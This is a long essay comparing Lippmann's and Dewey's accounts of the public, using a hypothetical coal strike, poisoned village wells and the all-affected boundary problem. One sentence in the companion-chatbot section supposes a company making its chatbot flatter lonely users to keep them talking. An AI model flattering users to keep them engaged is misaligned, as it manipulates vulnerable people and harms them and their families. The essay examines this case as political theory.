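|---|---|---|
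| 15 | Close | They want a quiet street |
| 15 | Close | They own shops and hope for noisy crowds |
| 15 | Close | They want to embarrass the mayor, who opposes the plan, and do not care about the street |
| 15 | Close | They misread the question and meant to keep the street open |
| 40 | Keep open | They fear that ambulances will take longer |

The plan to close the street wins by 60 votes to 40, although the most widely shared reason in the town belongs to the losing side. The result would have been the same if all sixty had wanted quiet, so the council cannot tell from the count whether the majority voted for the same reason. If someone then proposes a night market on the closed street, the council will learn that the shopkeepers and the people who wanted quiet had never wanted the same thing.

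Lippmann concludes that a vote "is a promise of support." Voters line up behind a candidate or proposal that somebody else has prepared, much as customers buy a car they did not design. He also likens an election to a battle, since it lets the larger side, which would probably win a fight, win without one. He justifies majority rule on the ground that a peaceful society has to make room for the power of numbers, and he finds the idea that majorities are wise absurd.

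Lippmann's view that elections register strength explains why the losers might accept a result, but not why every vote counts the same. A newspaper owner has far more power than a farmhand, yet each casts one ballot. Lippmann says that elections have come to register all kinds of force, not only physical force, which makes the difficulty worse because people have very unequal amounts of money and influence. He also mentions the South, where white people used force to keep Black citizens from voting. If an election only had to reflect who was stronger, nobody could call those elections unfair. Equal votes make more sense if each person has an equal claim to a say.

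### Whether a group needs a mind to hold a view

Someone could accept that society has no mind and still talk sensibly about what the public thinks. The philosopher Christian List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, separates three things that people may mean when they say that a group believes or wants something:

- An *aggregate* attitude is a summary of what the members think, reached by some rule such as a majority count.
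- A *common* attitude is one that every member holds, while also believing that the others hold it, that the others believe this too, and so on.
- A *corporate* attitude belongs to a group that is organized well enough to act as an agent in its own right, such as a court or a company.

Political scientists use "public opinion" to mean an aggregate attitude. Such an attitude requires no group mind, and the members need not even think of themselves as a group. So when Lippmann denies that society thinks, he rules out a corporate attitude, one held by the public as a single body, but not public opinion in the aggregate sense.

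In the vote on the main street, thirty of the hundred voters wanted the street closed, for quiet or for trade. Fifty-five wanted it open: forty who voted that way and fifteen who misread the ballot. The other fifteen cared only about the mayor. The town therefore had an aggregate opinion in favor of keeping the street open, and the vote produced the opposite result. Lippmann was right that the ballots did not show what the voters thought, but a careful interviewer could still have found out.

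The shopkeepers and the lovers of quiet want the same thing for incompatible reasons. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, describes a similar case in which all the scientists in a field accept the same theory over its rival. Half of them think it is simpler and that simplicity matters most, while the other half think it is less simple but explains more, and that explanation matters most. Another philosopher, Jennifer Lackey, would deny that this community believes the theory, since the members' reasons contradict one another. Pettigrew holds that it does, because the belief accounts for which projects the community funds, what it teaches and whom it hires.

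Pettigrew seems right. If so, mixed reasons alone do not show that people have no thought in common. The scientists have different reasons but share a belief. The voters who wanted to embarrass the mayor share only a mark on a ballot with the shopkeepers, so those two groups do lack a common thought.

An aggregate opinion is still much weaker than a person's will. List shows that a majority can contradict itself even when every member is consistent. Suppose one voter thinks that the main street is too noisy and that the town can afford to close it. A second agrees about the noise but thinks closing the street would cost too much. A third thinks the town can afford it but doesn't find the street too noisy. Two of the three say the street is too noisy, and two say the town can afford to close it, but two reject the statement that both are true. A pollster could therefore report opposite findings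 depending on how the question was worded. List adds that an aggregate attitude always depends on the rule used to combine the answers. This supports Lippmann's suspicion of anyone who claims to have found *the* will of the people.

The premise that only individuals think is probably too strong for organized groups. Pettigrew imagines a hundred people who watch a batch of pencil sharpeners go through a hundred safety tests. Each person believes that the batch failed one test and passed the rest, but each has a different failed test in mind. So nobody believes the batch is safe, yet for every test, ninety-nine people believe the batch passed. Pettigrew thinks that the group believes the batch is safe. Whether or not one calls that a belief, a factory that decided test by test would ship the sharpeners, but only because it had a rule for combining the answers. List says that a random collection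 of people, such as those who happen to be in Times Square, cannot hold corporate attitudes. The bystanders to a railroad strike usually cannot either.

Bystanders can sometimes acquire a common attitude, however. List cites a study of how Chinese families stopped binding their daughters' feet. Parents formed associations and pledged in public not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Since everyone heard the pledges, each family knew that others had made the same promise and that its daughters would be able to marry. People can also be badly wrong about what those around them think. In 1968, according to another study List cites, most white American adults greatly overestimated how many other white people supported racial segregation.

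Pettigrew ends by recommending that people stop attributing beliefs to groups, because listeners often cannot tell what the speaker means. For example, "Russia believed that Rasputin was evil" is about most Russians in 1916, while "Russia believed that Germany's demands would be mild" is about a few diplomats in 1917. Lippmann would have welcomed this advice, but someone can follow it and still think that many opinions are shared, as long as they say who shares them.

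### The publics that remain

In *The Phantom Public*, Lippmann chiefly trusted the people directly concerned in a dispute, and he regarded government officials as outsiders to most of the problems they deal with. Some readers still think he abolished the public altogether. *Directing the Herd* (RealClearBooks, 2026) says he reduced democracy to the periodic approval of decisions by experts who know what is good for everyone else. Its title comes from his phrase "the trampling and the roar of a bewildered herd," which does sound contemptuous, but he blamed the bewilderment on theories that treat society as one body with one purpose.

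Lippmann calls the directing public a phantom, but in the same passage he describes publics that are real. He defines a public as the people who are interested in an affair but can affect it only by supporting or opposing those who act. Such publics form around particular issues, and someone who belongs to one of them can be a party to a different dispute the same day. Dewey read the book this way when it came out. In his review, which Catalán translates, he says that the phantom is the public of the democratic theorists, and that Lippmann believes in a real public, or perhaps many.

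Lippmann thought that these publics could do some good if they had simple tests for deciding which side to support. His definition leaves it unclear who belongs to them, because "interested" can mean either paying attention or having something at stake. Farmers who live below a planned dam but have not heard about it are interested only in the second sense, so they would not belong to a public made up of people who are paying attention.

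## What Lippmann leaves to the public, and whether it is still democracy

The publics Lippmann believes in have a small job. He compares them to people who reach the theater in the middle of the third act and leave before the last curtain, so he asks them to help end a crisis, not to work out who is right. They do this by backing a side that is willing to live by a workable rule against a side that simply wants its own way. They serve as a reserve of force for disputes that neither the parties nor officials settle, so most of the time they need do nothing.

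"Rule" here covers laws, contracts, customs and the methods of enforcing them. Lippmann argues that bystanders have little stake in the content of a particular rule, but they do have a stake in people following rules and changing them in an orderly way. He concludes that they need to judge only whether a rule is defective and who is most likely to mend it. He admits that acting "intelligently but in ignorance" sounds paradoxical, but he thinks people can do it with the right tests.

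### A coal strike, taken through the tests

Suppose a coal company pays nine hundred miners by the ton and docks their pay for any car with too much rock in it. In October the company halves the amount of rock it allows. The union, which most of the miners belong to, calls a strike, and by December the nearby towns are short of coal. The townspeople don't know how much rock a careful miner can keep out of a car.

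A group called Citizens for Warm Homes runs newspaper advertisements supporting the company. Lippmann expects every interested group to call itself the public if it can, and he doubts that ordinary readers can see through the propaganda. He tells them to insist on open debate, because rival advocates will probably expose one another. Here the union discovers that mine owners fund the group. Lippmann doesn't mind owners arguing for their own interests, but he objects to the disguise. If the public backs one party by mistake, the settlement will last only as long as the public keeps watching. He compares the winner to a man whom six policemen place on the chest of Jack Dempsey, the heavyweight champion, before they go home.

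Under the test of *assent*, the public checks whether the people who must live under a new rule have agreed to it. The company could plead an emergency as its reason for not asking the miners, but coal prices had been falling for a year, so it had time to ask. To find out what the miners think, the public looks to their spokesmen. The union's elected officers object to the rule. The company cannot reply that the union's members secretly like it, but it may say that the officers do not speak for the nonunion men. If some members criticize the officers but stay on strike, the disagreement is the union's own affair. If they threaten to defy the officers, the public should rely on the officers' word only until the next union election.

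The test of *conformity* is whether people follow the rule. Lippmann considers a rule defective if people break it very often, however noble it sounds. Before the strike, a third of the miners were hiding rock at the bottom of their cars. (Prohibition, in its sixth year when the book came out, seems an obvious case, though Lippmann does not mention it here.) He adds that people who openly criticize a rule at some risk to themselves probably have an arguable case. The towns can now tell that something is wrong with the company's rule, but not what.

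They decide whom to support by the test of *inquiry*, identifying which party is least willing to submit its whole claim to an investigation and abide by the result. The union agrees to an inquiry by the state mining board. The company may object that the board favors unions, but then it has to propose another tribunal, and it rejects every one. The towns should therefore back the union for now, perhaps by boycotting the company's coal, even though the union may be wrong about the rock. Lippmann calls this the most generally useful of his tests, but he acknowledges that under it a party with a just claim may have to wait, and may lose.

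Under pressure, the company offers a new rule that deductions will be "reasonable." Lippmann has three tests for a proposed rule, all of them about procedure:

- **Clarification.** The rule must include a way of settling what it means. "Reasonable" fails until the parties name an umpire to examine disputed cars.
- **Amendment by consent.** The parties must be able to change the rule without another strike. If one of them refuses to renegotiate, a set procedure should bring the disagreement into the open. Lippmann expects the public to interfere so clumsily that both sides will try to avoid it the next time.
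- **Due notice.** Nobody may propose a change without warning. Bystanders cannot say whether sixty days is long enough, since that depends on how far ahead the miners and the company plan, but they can see whether the agreement contains a notice period.

Suppose that both sides accept an inquiry and both offer contracts with an umpire, a way to make changes and a notice period. They disagree only on whether a car of coal may contain 5 or 8 percent rock. Both sides do equally well on Lippmann's tests, so he wants the towns to stay neutral, even if their houses are cold.

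Few voters will follow any dispute this closely. Lippmann's cruder rule for them is to support the "Ins," the party in power, when things are going well and the "Outs," the opposition, when they are going badly. He reasons that a party in office gradually ties itself to particular interests and can no longer restrain them. If the governor has let three coal strikes drag on because mine owners are his friends, the other party deserves a turn, even if its coal policy is almost the same. Lippmann expects the parties' policies to be similar, and writes that one might call a nation politically stable when its elections decide nothing of radical consequence.

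### Whether bystanders could apply the tests

The tests rely on facts that a newspaper can get right. A reporter can much more easily find out whether the company consulted the union than how much rock belongs in a ton of coal. This fits Lippmann's earlier view that news is reliable where somebody keeps a record, since an offer of arbitration is usually in writing.

But the public often still has to consider the merits. Suppose the company says it will accept an inquiry into the October rule, while the union wants one into the whole pay scale. Each can accuse the other of refusing to submit its "whole claim." To judge between them, the townspeople would need inside knowledge of whether the rule makes sense apart from the pay scale. They would need similar knowledge to tell a real emergency from an excuse. They would also learn about the offers and refusals partly from press agents, whose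 influence on the news Lippmann had described three years earlier.

A party may also have good reason to refuse an inquiry. Strikers who live on their savings may have to give in before a three-month investigation ends. Lippmann grants that tribunals are not always impartial and lets a party object to one as long as it proposes another. Proposing another does not help if all the available tribunals have the same bias, or if the delay decides the dispute.

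One of Lippmann's controversies shows what outsiders can achieve by judging experts. During the First World War, army psychologists tested more than 1.7 million soldiers, and they later announced that the average mental age of the white draftees was about thirteen. In the autumn of 1922 Lippmann attacked such claims in *The New Republic*, especially those of Lewis Terman, a Stanford psychologist whose tests had been a basis for the army's. In *Democracy and Expertise in the Lippmann-Terman Controversy*, Arnold-Forster argues that the quarrel shaped *The Phantom Public*, which he reads as a minimal theory of how amateurs can control experts through public controversy. Most readers could not check Terman's statistics, but they could see whether he behaved like a scientist. Terman answered with sarcasm, which a Princeton colleague told him was a mistake. His publishers advised him to withdraw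 with as few words as possible, and he did so in a six-sentence letter.

Lippmann won the exchange, but his win gave amateurs little control. As Arnold-Forster recounts, the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring soon published a better defense of the tests in the same magazine. Lippmann had objected to their time limits, and Boring replied that intelligence was like power in physics, the amount of work someone can do in a given time. Terman became president of the American Psychological Association in 1923, and by the end of the decade his school tests sold hundreds of thousands of copies a year. Even if Lippmann was right that such tests did not measure inborn ability, Terman's temper was poor evidence for it, and readers who judged by manner alone might have sided with Boring a few months later.

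Lippmann offered his tests only as a basis for discussion. He wanted schools to teach people how to use them and the builders of institutions to take them into account. A state labor board could, for example, publish a list of the inquiries each party had accepted or refused. The townspeople would then have to trust the board, but that is far easier than learning the coal business. The tests seem workable where somebody keeps such a record honestly. But Lippmann also says that the public's problems are the ones institutions cannot handle, where precedents are lacking and propaganda is heavy. Bystanders therefore most need the tests in the disputes that are least likely to have a trustworthy record.

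### Whether silence means assent

Lippmann writes that the public learns of a problem "only when somebody objects," and that there is a solution when nobody objects any longer. In his chapter on assent, he argues more carefully that a workable rule that has people's assent will not provoke much protest or disobedience, so widespread protest is a sign that assent is missing. But a lack of protest does not show that people assent, because they may be quiet out of fear or because nobody has told them what is going on.

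Suppose the coal company owns the miners' houses and evicts anyone who complains. Nobody strikes or hides rock, so the rule appears to pass the tests of assent and conformity, but only because the miners are afraid. The South was a real case, and Lippmann knew that force kept Black citizens there from voting. People who risk violence when they try to vote run a similar risk when they protest, so worse violence may make the arrangement look more peaceful from outside.

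Lippmann partly concedes this. He writes that public opinion does not challenge even absolute power if that power provokes no crisis, and that somebody else must challenge it first. This may well describe accurately how publics behave, but as advice it fails people who cannot safely be the first to challenge power. He also tells the public to leave disputes between a few individuals to the courts and similar bodies, and to take account of protests on behalf of a relatively large number, but intimidation works by keeping that number small.

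Lippmann's reasoning suggests a fix. He treats criticism as better evidence when it puts the critic at risk, so one objector in a company town should count for more than one in a town where people complain freely. Bystanders could also ask what happens to people who object. If the last three miners who complained lost their houses, the silence of the other 897 is evidence of nothing except perhaps fear. Bystanders could apply this test without understanding coal mining, and it would fit easily among the others.

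Lippmann's tests work less well when people do not know what is harming them. Suppose waste from the mine seeps into the wells of a village downstream, and the villagers fall ill without knowing why. They have not objected, so for Lippmann's public there is no problem. They do not work under the miners' contract, so nobody asks for their assent to it, and its notice period does not help them. The expert bureaus Lippmann proposed in 1922 might discover the poison, but they would report it to officials, not to the village. A company could similarly mistake users' silence about an AI system's values for approval. Arnold-Forster finds related gaps in the tests, since Lippmann gives no guidance on cases where somebody unjustly breaks a rule and nobody objects, or where a minority is at the mercy of a tyrannical majority.

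### Did Lippmann want experts to rule?

Scholars have argued more about whether Lippmann was a democrat than about the tests. In 1987 the media scholar James Carey wrote that Lippmann considered voters "inherently incompetent to direct public affairs." On Carey's reading, Lippmann placed his hopes in experts, "a new order of samurai," who would make democracy work for the masses whether or not the masses wanted it.

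Schudson answered that Lippmann wanted experts to inform officials, not to rule. He could not find the samurai phrase anywhere in Lippmann's writing and connected it with the novelist H. G. Wells, whom Lippmann admired. He also pointed out that Carey had described both writers fairly in a 1982 essay. Schudson suspects that Carey's view hardened because the Reagan years made him and other scholars on the left mourn a public life that seemed to have disappeared.

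*The Phantom Public* supports Schudson on the main point. Experts play little part in the book, and Lippmann trusts the miners and the mine owners to settle the coal dispute.

Neither side has the quotations quite right. The closest phrase to Carey's in *The Phantom Public* is a complaint that reformers assume voters are "inherently competent" to direct affairs, or are at least becoming so. Rejecting this assumption does not imply that voters are inherently incompetent, just as denying that people are born able to read does not imply that they are stupid. Schudson doubts that Lippmann used the word "incompetent," but Lippmann did write in 1925 of "the incompetence of democracy," referring to the system rather than to voters' abilities.

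Schudson also accused the historian Thomas Bender of wrongly attributing to Lippmann the remark that outsiders are ignorant and meddlesome. Lippmann did write it, but in the sentence just before, he explains that the insider can decide "not because he is inherently a better man" but because he is in a position to understand and to act. This supports Schudson's larger claim that Lippmann was describing people's position and not their ability.

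Sue Curry Jansen, another media scholar, agreed with Schudson, arguing in 2009 that the conflict between Lippmann and Dewey was a later construction. Arnold-Forster accepts their argument and says the scholars who constructed the conflict wanted to argue for a more cultural approach to communication studies. He adds that Lippmann passed up a chance to answer Dewey in August 1927, when he declined to review *The Public and Its Problems* for *The Nation*. Lippmann was writing another book at the time, and his father had died.

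Carey has had defenders. Bjørkdahl, in *Lippmann, Dewey, and Democracy in a Hailstorm*, reports that Lana Rakow has challenged the evidence behind the revised picture of Lippmann and restated Carey's case for participation. Anna Shechtman and John Durham Peters think that Carey overdrew the contrast and made Dewey look too good, but that he was right to look to the 1920s for precedents to today's problems with media and democracy. Nøhr, dos Reis and Herborth (2025), in *After Post‐Truth*, still prefer to read the exchange as a debate. They take from Dewey the idea that democracy is more than voting every few years, and from Lippmann the advice to study how rulers and ruled actually communicate, rather than how one might wish they did. This would be a reasonable way to use the two writers even if nobody in the 1920s had noticed a debate, since their positions can conflict whether or not they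 ever argued.

Nathan Crick makes a stronger criticism than Carey's, and it does not depend on Lippmann's views about experts. Crick compares Lippmann with his younger self. According to Bjørkdahl's summary of Crick's essay, Lippmann saw social movements as instruments of progress in *A Preface to Politics* (1913), but by 1925 he no longer trusted ordinary people to add anything creative to politics.

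Whether the role Lippmann leaves the public still counts as democracy depends on how strictly the term is defined. Dewey, reviewing the book in 1925, called it "a statement of faith in a pruned and temperate democratic theory." Malmberg, in *Lippmann or Dewey?*, calls the image of Lippmann as anti-democratic an "optical illusion." He places Lippmann in the tradition of the Federalists of 1787–88, who wanted elected representatives to govern a large republic, and Dewey with their Anti-Federalist opponents, who wanted power to stay more local. Carey charged that Lippmann "took the public out of politics." Schudson replies that elections do this in every representative democracy, since voters hand the daily work of governing to someone else.

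Lippmann insists on a real choice between parties. Without one, he says, a country is either under some form of dictatorship or at the mercy of politicians scheming in the lobbies. He says he is asking the public to give up a pretense, not any function it actually performs. If democracy means that people can discuss their rulers freely and remove them without bloodshed, he is a democrat.

In a Tanner Lecture, Calhoun (2024) makes a criticism of Lippmann that is harder to dismiss than Carey's. He reads Lippmann as saying that political insiders inevitably do the real work of solving problems, that most people are bystanders, and that democracy should consist mainly of elections that check abuses of power. This is close to what Lippmann says about voters, but it leaves out that the miners are also insiders when the question is coal.

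Lippmann's public can take sides in a dispute but has no way to start one. Between crises, he says, it leaves its proxies with a "professional public" of more or less eminent people, and most issues never reach anyone else. The villagers with the poisoned wells can vote for the Outs, but neither party has heard of the wells. Before Lippmann's tests could help them, the villagers would have to discover what was making them ill and that their neighbors had the same illness.

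## Dewey's definition of a public and why he thought it was in eclipse

In *The Public and Its Problems*, Dewey starts with how people's actions affect others and only then asks what anyone thinks about it. If a mine has poisoned villagers' wells and nobody has objected, Dewey would still put the villagers at the center of a public. They do not yet belong to one in Lippmann's sense, because there is no dispute to follow.

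### From a private conversation to a public

Dewey calls a conversation between two people private as long as its effects, helpful or harmful, stop with them. But when two merchants plan to monopolize a market, or Catiline, the Roman senator who plotted to overthrow the republic, talks to a fellow conspirator, the results reach many other people. These results are *indirect consequences*, the effects of a transaction on people who took no part in it.

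Dewey defines the public as everyone affected by the indirect consequences of a transaction to such an extent that "it is deemed necessary to have those consequences systematically cared ..." These people are outside the transaction and cannot control it, so they need others to look after their interests. He calls anyone who does this an official, including judges, legislators and ordinary voters. Voters act for the public when they cast a ballot, and they can betray it just as a senator can. In Dewey's account, a public with officials to act for it is a state.

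Dewey's historical example is the blood feud. In early societies, an injured man had to get even by himself, and the quarrel was nobody else's business. But both men's friends and relatives joined in, until whole families were fighting for generations. Once people recognized what feuds were doing to them, Dewey says, a public formed and set up ways of making peace, such as payments to the injured side.

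Dewey does not use "public" to mean socially beneficial. Farmers and grocers benefit the community by feeding it, though their business is private, while war is a public activity and has been one of the most regular activities of states.

The definition also gives Dewey an answer to Lippmann's argument that the public is a phantom. Dewey agrees that only individuals think, decide and act. Theorists who looked for a public among the people who act therefore found only private persons, and some concluded that the public was a fiction. Dewey instead defines a public by what happens to its members, so it can exist without a collective mind.

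Lippmann and Dewey could both be right, since they are talking about different things. Lippmann denies that one lasting body holds opinions and directs events. Dewey says that groups of people share an interest in controlling something that affects them, and people can share an interest without having an opinion about it. A pollster who accepts Dewey's definition therefore has a reason to go to the village, but can't assume that the villagers have a view to report.

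### What is fact and what depends on perception

Dewey considers it plain fact that people act together, that their actions have results, and that they notice some of these results and try to secure or avoid them. He also counts it as fact that some results reach outsiders, who can control them only indirectly. He hypothesizes that the people whom these results seriously affect, "for good or for evil," form a group distinctive enough to need a name, and that this explains why states exist.

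Dewey thinks the hypothesis also explains why there are many states and not just one. In his account, mountains used to keep the consequences of what people did from reaching the other side, so separate states formed. A philosopher who bases the state on universal reason has to explain why a mountain range would separate states, since reason is the same on both sides.

Dewey says consequences are important enough to create a public when they reach far in space or time, keep recurring in a settled way, or cannot be undone. Communities tax childless people to pay for schools, for example, partly because a child who misses an education can rarely make it up later. These are all matters of degree, and Dewey says there is no ready-made line, so people have to find out by experiment where to draw it.

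Dewey's definition depends partly on perception, because he calls a transaction private when its consequences are confined to the parties "or are thought to be confined" to them. When people believed that impiety brought famine and defeat on the whole community, worship was a public matter and priests were public officials. Once they stopped believing this, religion became private. Dewey accepts that, given the old belief, persecuting unbelievers was as justifiable as punishing any other crime. He also says that people make mistakes about consequences. His account therefore explains what a community treats as public, but deciding what it *should* treat as public requires finding out the actual consequences.

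The villagers have the opposite problem, since the poison is real but nobody has noticed it. Dewey is inconsistent about such cases. In one passage, he says that serious and lasting consequences bring a public into existence, though it is at first "unorganized and formless." In another, he says that a public arises from the *perception* of consequences.

Dewey's idea of an *inchoate public*, people who share such consequences but have not recognized one another or organized, offers a solution. The villagers are an inchoate public from the day the waste reaches their wells, but they need to perceive the cause before they can organize. This seems the better reading, because otherwise a company could prevent a public from existing by hiding the poison. But it leaves a gap in the definition, since somebody has to deem it necessary to deal with the consequences and Dewey does not say who.

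### Too much public

Dewey thought that most of the American public was in this inchoate condition, which he called an eclipse. Many consequences, he wrote, "are felt rather than perceived." People suffer from them but do not trace them to their source. During the First World War, politicians urged American farmers to grow more, prices rose, and farmers took on mortgages to expand. After the war, impoverished countries stopped buying, and the farmers, who had no control over these events, were left with heavy debts and a smaller market.

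Dewey's best-known illustration is Muscle Shoals in Alabama, where the federal government had invested during the war in making nitrogen, which armies and farmers both needed. The plant's future then became a political dispute. Judging it well required knowledge of science, agriculture, industry and finance, and Dewey asked how many voters had that knowledge or the time to acquire it. Voters never decided the question directly, but the legislators who had to settle it were confused and paralyzed too. Meanwhile, inventors found cheaper ways to make nitrates, so anyone who had mastered the subject had to start again.

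Lippmann could have written all of this, but Dewey concludes that "there is too much public." Modern industry has so many indirect consequences that each person belongs to several publics at once, and these publics cut across one another. A southern voter who believed in states' rights supported national prohibition because liquor came into his dry county from outside. A farmer who distrusted the federal government wanted it to regulate the railroads because their rates were too high. Each man's belief in local government conflicted with his wish to solve a particular problem, and he could not use old party principles to decide which mattered more.

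Dewey gives other reasons why these publics could not identify themselves. People moved around too much to form lasting attachments. The movies, radio and the motor car competed for their attention, and he noticed that people soon grew bored with talk of politics but happily discussed makes of car. The institutions they had inherited were also an obstacle, because earlier publics had built them for other purposes. For example, all the political parties had endorsed giving Congress the power to regulate child labor, yet the constitutional amendment to do so was nowhere near adoption. Dewey took this as a sign that the public could not use its own political machinery, though it might also mean that the amendment's opponents were better organized.

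Lippmann might reply that a public too scattered to find itself is still a phantom. Dewey, unlike Lippmann, would expect people to start behaving as a public once they learn what is harming them and have some agency through which to act. A chemist's report on the well water would be a fair test of this in one village, but the claim would be much harder to test for a whole nation with hundreds of such problems at once.

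### The Great Community and the robber band

Dewey called the large, interdependent industrial society of his time the *Great Society*. It would become a *Great Community* if its members understood how they affected one another and shared in directing their common life. People form a community only when they know the results of their joint activity and value them as something they share. Interdependence like that between a miner and a family that burns his coal is not enough, since Dewey says that even atoms and sheep act together. He thought a community required communication above all. Americans had the telegraph and cheap printing, but they lacked common symbols to make sense of the life these inventions had created.

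Dewey did not expect the ideal ever to be fully realized. He thought the Great Community would have to rest on small local ones, because people form deep attachments only face to face. Unless local life revived, he wrote, the public could not find itself. But he put the prospects for rebuilding local communities outside the scope of his discussion and offered only some hopeful signs. This is a large omission, since by his own account the forces that broke up those communities had caused the public's eclipse.

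For Dewey, a good group has a common interest that leaves its members free to take a full part in the other groups they belong to. A band of robbers fails this test. A robber may use his talents fully in the band and work loyally for its common interest, but he has to suppress whatever in him could grow only through the ties he has, or could have, to a family, a trade and a town. The band survives by isolating itself from other groups. A good citizen's memberships, by contrast, strengthen one another. Dewey had made a similar point in *Democracy and Education*, where, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he listed criminal conspiracies alongside businesses that prey on the public while serving it.

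Some groups that look respectable fail the test, such as the mine owners' front group, Citizens for Warm Homes, which could not tell its neighbors who paid for its advertisements. But groups that deserve protection may fail it too. People who helped slaves escape and members of persecuted churches have had to hide what they were doing from their neighbors. They hid to protect themselves from harm, unlike robbers, who hide because they harm others. Telling these cases apart requires judging what a group does as well as how isolated it is.

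### Lippmann's bystanders and Dewey's affected people

Both writers think that who belongs to a public depends on the issue, but they choose almost opposite people. Lippmann's public consists of interested bystanders, whose only power is to back one side or the other, and he says the "true public" has to purge itself of self-interested groups. Dewey's public consists of people who have something at stake. The coal mine shows where the two definitions part:

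| People | In Lippmann's true public? | In Dewey's public? |
|---|---|---|
| Miners and owners arguing over pay | No, they are the parties | No, they take part directly |
| Townspeople short of coal who want any workable settlement | Yes | Yes, the strike affects them |
| A newspaper reader far away who follows the strike but is not affected by it | Yes | No |
| Villagers who do not know their wells are poisoned | No | Yes, an inchoate one |
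| Villagers demanding that the company clean the wells | No, they are now a party | Yes |

The townspeople count as members of the public under both definitions because Lippmann's bystanders may have something to lose, like the farmers in his example of a railroad strike. He requires only that, as members of the public, they care about reaching a workable settlement and not about which side gains.

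Lippmann excludes interested groups because the public's support for a winning party does not last. That is a good reason not to count distant newspaper readers as part of the villagers' strength, but not to leave out the villagers themselves, who will still be drinking the water after others lose interest. However, the villagers would be bad judges of how much the company owes them, and a bystander with nothing to gain might be fairer. Dewey's public is therefore the better source on what a decision does to people, while Lippmann's is better suited to judging impartially.

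### Future people, tiny harms and a companion chatbot

Suppose the mine buries its waste in a pit with a lining that will last eighty years. The people who live there afterwards fit Dewey's definition well, because the effects on them will be serious and perhaps impossible to undo, but they cannot organize or choose officials now. Dewey calls children and other dependents the public's special wards, and future people could have a similar status. Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* mentions proxies as a way to represent minors, future generations and animals. However, a proxy cannot consult people who have not been born, and they can never vote a bad proxy out. Dewey's definition can give future people a claim on the decision, but decision-makers will hear only other people's views.

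Other consequences reach nearly everyone but hardly matter to any one person. If a power company overcharges forty million households by ten cents a month, it takes $48 million a year, but no household loses enough to justify spending an afternoon on it, so in practice only the company will probably hire a lawyer. Dewey's definition can include these households, because the consequences may need systematic attention even if nobody suffers much. Arrhenius thinks people should have influence in proportion to what they have at stake, so each household would get a very small say, but together they could outweigh the company.

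People talk to a companion chatbot as they might to a friend or partner. The direct parties are the users and the company that runs it, so on a strict reading of Dewey, the users are not the public for their own conversations, however much those conversations change their lives. His account could still cover them in other ways. The company sets the terms, and Dewey thought a public might intervene where the parties to a transaction are very unequal, as legislatures do when they limit children's working hours. Users may also affect one another. If the company finds that flattery keeps lonely people talking and makes the chatbot flatter everyone, each user lives with the effects of other people's conversations.

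A man whose wife talks to the chatbot until two in the morning is a clearer case, since he took no part in the conversation. Dewey thought that families seldom need officials to deal with effects inside the home, because everyone there notices them at once. But if the same thing were happening in a hundred thousand homes, and each affected spouse blamed the marriage, those spouses would be an inchoate public, because they would feel the consequences without perceiving their common source.

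People who have never used the chatbot are harder to classify. A single man may find it harder to meet anyone if many people around him prefer the chatbot's company. Until research shows whether companion chatbots have this effect, nobody can say whether he belongs to the public. A developer that surveyed only its users would miss both him and the families.

### Who decides who is affected?

Whether the husband and the single man should get a say is a case of what political philosophers call the *boundary problem*, the question of who should have a right to take part in which decisions. Arrhenius gives the example of Barsebäck, a nuclear plant on the Swedish coast opposite Copenhagen. Swedes chose the site through their parliament, while the Danes had hardly any influence, although all of Copenhagen lay within forty kilometers of the reactors. A vote among Swedes could have followed a fair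 procedure and still have left out many of the people in danger.

Dewey's definition is close to the *all-affected principle*, which holds that people whom a decision affects in relevant ways should have some influence over it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the intuition that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. He adds that the principle often conflicts with the standard view of political inclusion.

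The political theorist Frederick Whelan objected in 1983 that the principle leads to an infinite regress. Before the affected people can vote, someone must decide who they are. If that decision must also be democratic, the people it affects should make it, and someone must first identify those people. Arrhenius replies that who is affected depends on which effects matter and what the decision would do to people, so a vote is the wrong way to settle it. This seems right about the wells, since no vote can change what is in the water. It helps less when people disagree about which effects matter, because whoever runs the decision still has to adopt somebody's answer. Arrhenius can leave that difficulty open because he offers the principle as an ideal for judging institutions, not as a procedure to follow each time.

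The philosopher David Miller raises another objection, that nobody can tell who is affected until they know what the decision will be. Arrhenius answers with an example. Suppose one policy gives group X a benefit of 10 and group Y a loss of 10, while the other gives X a benefit of 5 and leaves Y no better or worse off. Group Y has 10 units at stake whichever policy is chosen, so it should have a say.

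But this lets whoever writes the list of options decide who is affected. If the mining company considers only two places to dump its waste, and both drain equally into the village wells, the villagers have nothing at stake in the choice between them. They would have much at stake if someone added a third site. Miller warned that counting every possible option would bring the whole human race into every decision. Robert Goodin, another political theorist, is less troubled by that prospect. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011) argues that an ideal world would have no limit on who gets a vote, but would still limit what people may vote about.

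The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick tried to show that the principle is absurd. If four men propose to a woman, her answer matters greatly to all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Arrhenius replies that influence comes in different kinds and amounts. The woman should have a veto, while the suitors may try to win her over. He also excludes some effects, such as one person's disgust at what another reads in private. In the chatbot case, the wife could decide whether to use it, her husband could try to persuade her, and families together might claim a right to be heard on how the company designs it. A neighbor who merely dislikes the idea of such friendships would have no say.

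*Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* separates who is entitled to a say from how to organize them. It treats the principle as a claim about who belongs in political constituencies "existing or latent." A latent constituency is much like an inchoate public, and the idea suggests that people can be entitled to a say before there is an institution through which they can have it.

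Noortje Marres, who studies science, technology and politics, is more interested in how such people come together. In *Issues spark a public into being*, Marres (2005) credits both Lippmann and Dewey with the idea that issues call publics into existence. Carrigan (2019), in *The analytical space where 'publics' meet 'problems'*, reproduces a passage in which she says the pragmatists warned against assuming that issues are simply "out there" for experts to understand. People also have to mobilize around them. Marres (2007) uses the two writers to explain why the way people form an issue matters for democracy, a question she thinks earlier research on technical controversies had not fully answered.

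This bears on the boundary problem because the way people describe an issue helps decide whom it seems to concern. If the village's trouble is described as "mine waste," it seems to concern everyone downstream. If it is described as "jobs in the valley," the miners' families come first and the wells may drop out of the discussion. But if a public exists only once an issue has formed, villagers who do not know about the poison are also left out, just as they are in Lippmann's account. Marres's argument therefore works best as an explanation of how an inchoate public organizes, while Dewey's indirect consequences show who already had a claim.

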